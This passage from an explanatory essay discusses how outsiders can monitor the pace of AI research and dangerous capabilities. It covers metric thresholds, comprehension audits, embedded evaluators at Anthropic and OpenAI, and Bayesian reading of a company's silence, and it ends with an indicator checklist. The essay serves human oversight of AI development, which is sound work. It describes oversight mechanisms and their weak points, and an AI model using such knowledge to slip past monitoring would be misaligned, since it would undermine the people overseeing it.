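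The strongest criticism of such metrics, from Bodkin and colleagues, is that nobody has said what values would be too high. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, where leading means doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. OpenAI has published similar figures, but neither company has set levels at which these metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a partial exception, since the policy Cotra describes sets it at a doubling of the overall pace of progress. But that pace is much harder to measure than the share of work that Claude leads.

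A company could set a threshold for each of four metrics and agree to act when any two cross their thresholds. Suppose each metric has a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 70% chance of detecting real acceleration, and that errors in the metrics are independent. If the company acted on any single alarm, it would have a 34% chance of acting on a false one. Requiring two alarms would reduce that chance to 5% and still detect real acceleration 92% of the time.

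Bodkin and colleagues propose a different trigger, the *comprehension audit*. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They must understand the design and the code's behavior thoroughly, and the results well, but they don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does. If they fail, they stop work on that piece and on any release that depends on it until they pass. A team that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything.

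Auditors need to examine only a sample of projects. If a tenth of a company's projects would fail, 20 audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one failure. This indicator should also remain observable as AI takes over more of the work, because auditors test people and can do so as long as someone is responsible for the work. However, it measures oversight and only indirectly measures what AI can do. A team may fail because the AI's work was too advanced to follow or because nobody bothered to read it. The audits would also slow a company down relative to competitors that don't hold them, and so far they are only a proposal.

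### Agreeing access before it is needed

A company has the most reason to refuse outsiders access to its results after something alarming has happened. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to give outsiders access beforehand, on different terms.

For its study of AI research at Anthropic, METR had access to data on training methods and forecasts for a future model, according to a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

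| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access like an employee's for six people | A scope agreed with each of four organisations |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions; in the acceleration study it could redact anything not already public | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |

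Anthropic gives one organisation broad access, which suits questions like the pace of research, where the evidence is scattered across many teams. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI gives several organisations narrower access, so a mistake by one is more likely to be noticed. METR is part of both arrangements and may be able to compare the two companies, but losing it would weaken both arrangements.

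Delays matter more when progress is fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the longest one grows by almost 80% during a three-month delay, so a report that was accurate when finished could be badly out of date by the time people read it.

Giving assessors access takes up the company's staff time and exposes its secrets to more people. Assessors also depend on the company's goodwill for their next visit, so they may soften their criticism. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study, which removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs Anthropic's goodwill for future access.

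The main objection is that Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report that the public has to trust METR's reading of the evidence. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and contrasts them with OpenAI's publication of internal data. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could obtain evidence that no voluntary agreement covers, but it would come late, and the public might still not see the results.

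The most useful term in the agreement was METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something. An agreement could go further and always allow the assessor to publish one of four grades (clearly below the threshold, close to it, above it, or impossible to tell) and to say whether the company had withheld the reasons. These grades would give competitors little help. Anthropic's grade in August would probably have been "close to the threshold".

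### Deciding in advance what silence means

Some results will still go missing, and readers will have to interpret the gap. In 1942, Georgy Flerov took the lack of fission papers in foreign journals as a sign of secret work. As the story is usually told, he had gone to a library to see how foreign physicists had responded to a discovery he helped make in 1940, that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron.

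The strength of such an inference depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the silence is under each explanation:

likelihood ratio = P(silence | secret programme) / P(silence | no secret programme)

Suppose there was a 90% chance that journals would be silent if there were a secret weapons programme, and a 10% chance that they would be silent without one, because the war had moved physicists to other work and interrupted the post. Silence is then 9 times as likely with a programme as without one. Someone who had thought a secret programme 20% likely starts with odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 4, or about 69%.

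An AI company's silence could be reassuring, alarming or meaningless, depending on what the company usually publishes. The illustrative figures below again start from a probability of 20%, this time that a model has a dangerous capability.

| The company's habit | Chance of silence with the capability | Chance of silence without it | Likelihood ratio | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
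| Announces impressive results | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 5% |
| Withholds only dangerous results | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| Withholds nearly everything | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |

In the last row, the company has become secretive about everything, so its silence moves the probability by only one percentage point. This is the likely outcome if AI companies stop publishing for commercial reasons. A future Flerov would find nothing about either dangerous or harmless capabilities.

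Readers can compare a company's reporting across related subjects to help work out why it stopped publishing results. If it stops reporting biology results but still publishes cybersecurity results, the reason is probably specific to biology. If it stops reporting both in the same month, and competitors stop too, a general policy is more likely. A policy that began years before the capability was plausible is poor evidence that the capability exists.

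If a single decision to stop publishing caused four silent quarters, the last three add almost no evidence to the first. Applying the ratio of 9 separately to each quarter, for a combined ratio of 9⁴ = 6,561, would therefore overstate the evidence from a long silence.

A company can make its silence easier to interpret by promising to report on a fixed date. Some internet companies have done this with a *warrant canary*, a regular statement that they have received no secret government orders, which they stop publishing if they receive one. An AI developer could promise to state every quarter whether its best model is below a given threshold. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold each quarter, and the company would then miss the deadline 90% of the time. If ordinary delays would make it miss 5% of deadlines when the model hasn't crossed, a missing report raises the probability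 of a crossing from 5% to 49%. Allowing 30 days' grace might cut the ordinary delays to 1%, and a report still missing after that would raise the probability to 83%.

The reports would take little effort, but the promise could hurt the company. If it missed a deadline because its lawyers were slow, it would alarm customers and regulators for no reason. A company could also report on time without providing information, by writing every quarter that it can't rule the capability out. Anthropic has said much the same about help for novices since May 2025. The rules therefore have to cover inconclusive answers as well as missing ones, for example by sending the question to outside experts after two inconclusive answers in a row.

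Sometimes readers should infer nothing from a missing result. METR tells readers not to treat its list of time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and may skip some releases. In May the list had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Without that notice, a reader might have wondered what METR had found.

### A checklist for writing an indicator

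1. List what has to remain true for anyone to read the indicator, and who could end each condition.
2. For each condition, ask what those people would do if the capability arrived, and what they would do if they only expected it.
3. Choose a replacement test now, and run it alongside the current one while models still get middling scores on both.
4. If the indicator needs people without the newest AI, set aside the money to pay them and decide how to choose their tasks.
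5. Add a second measure that a different organisation collects from a different source.
6. State the level that triggers action, who has to act, and how soon.
7. Put access in writing, including the right to publish a minimum result and to report a refusal.
8. Set a date for each result, and say how to treat one that is late, inconclusive or missing.
9. Record separately whether anyone ran the test, what it found, and which precautions were in place at the time.
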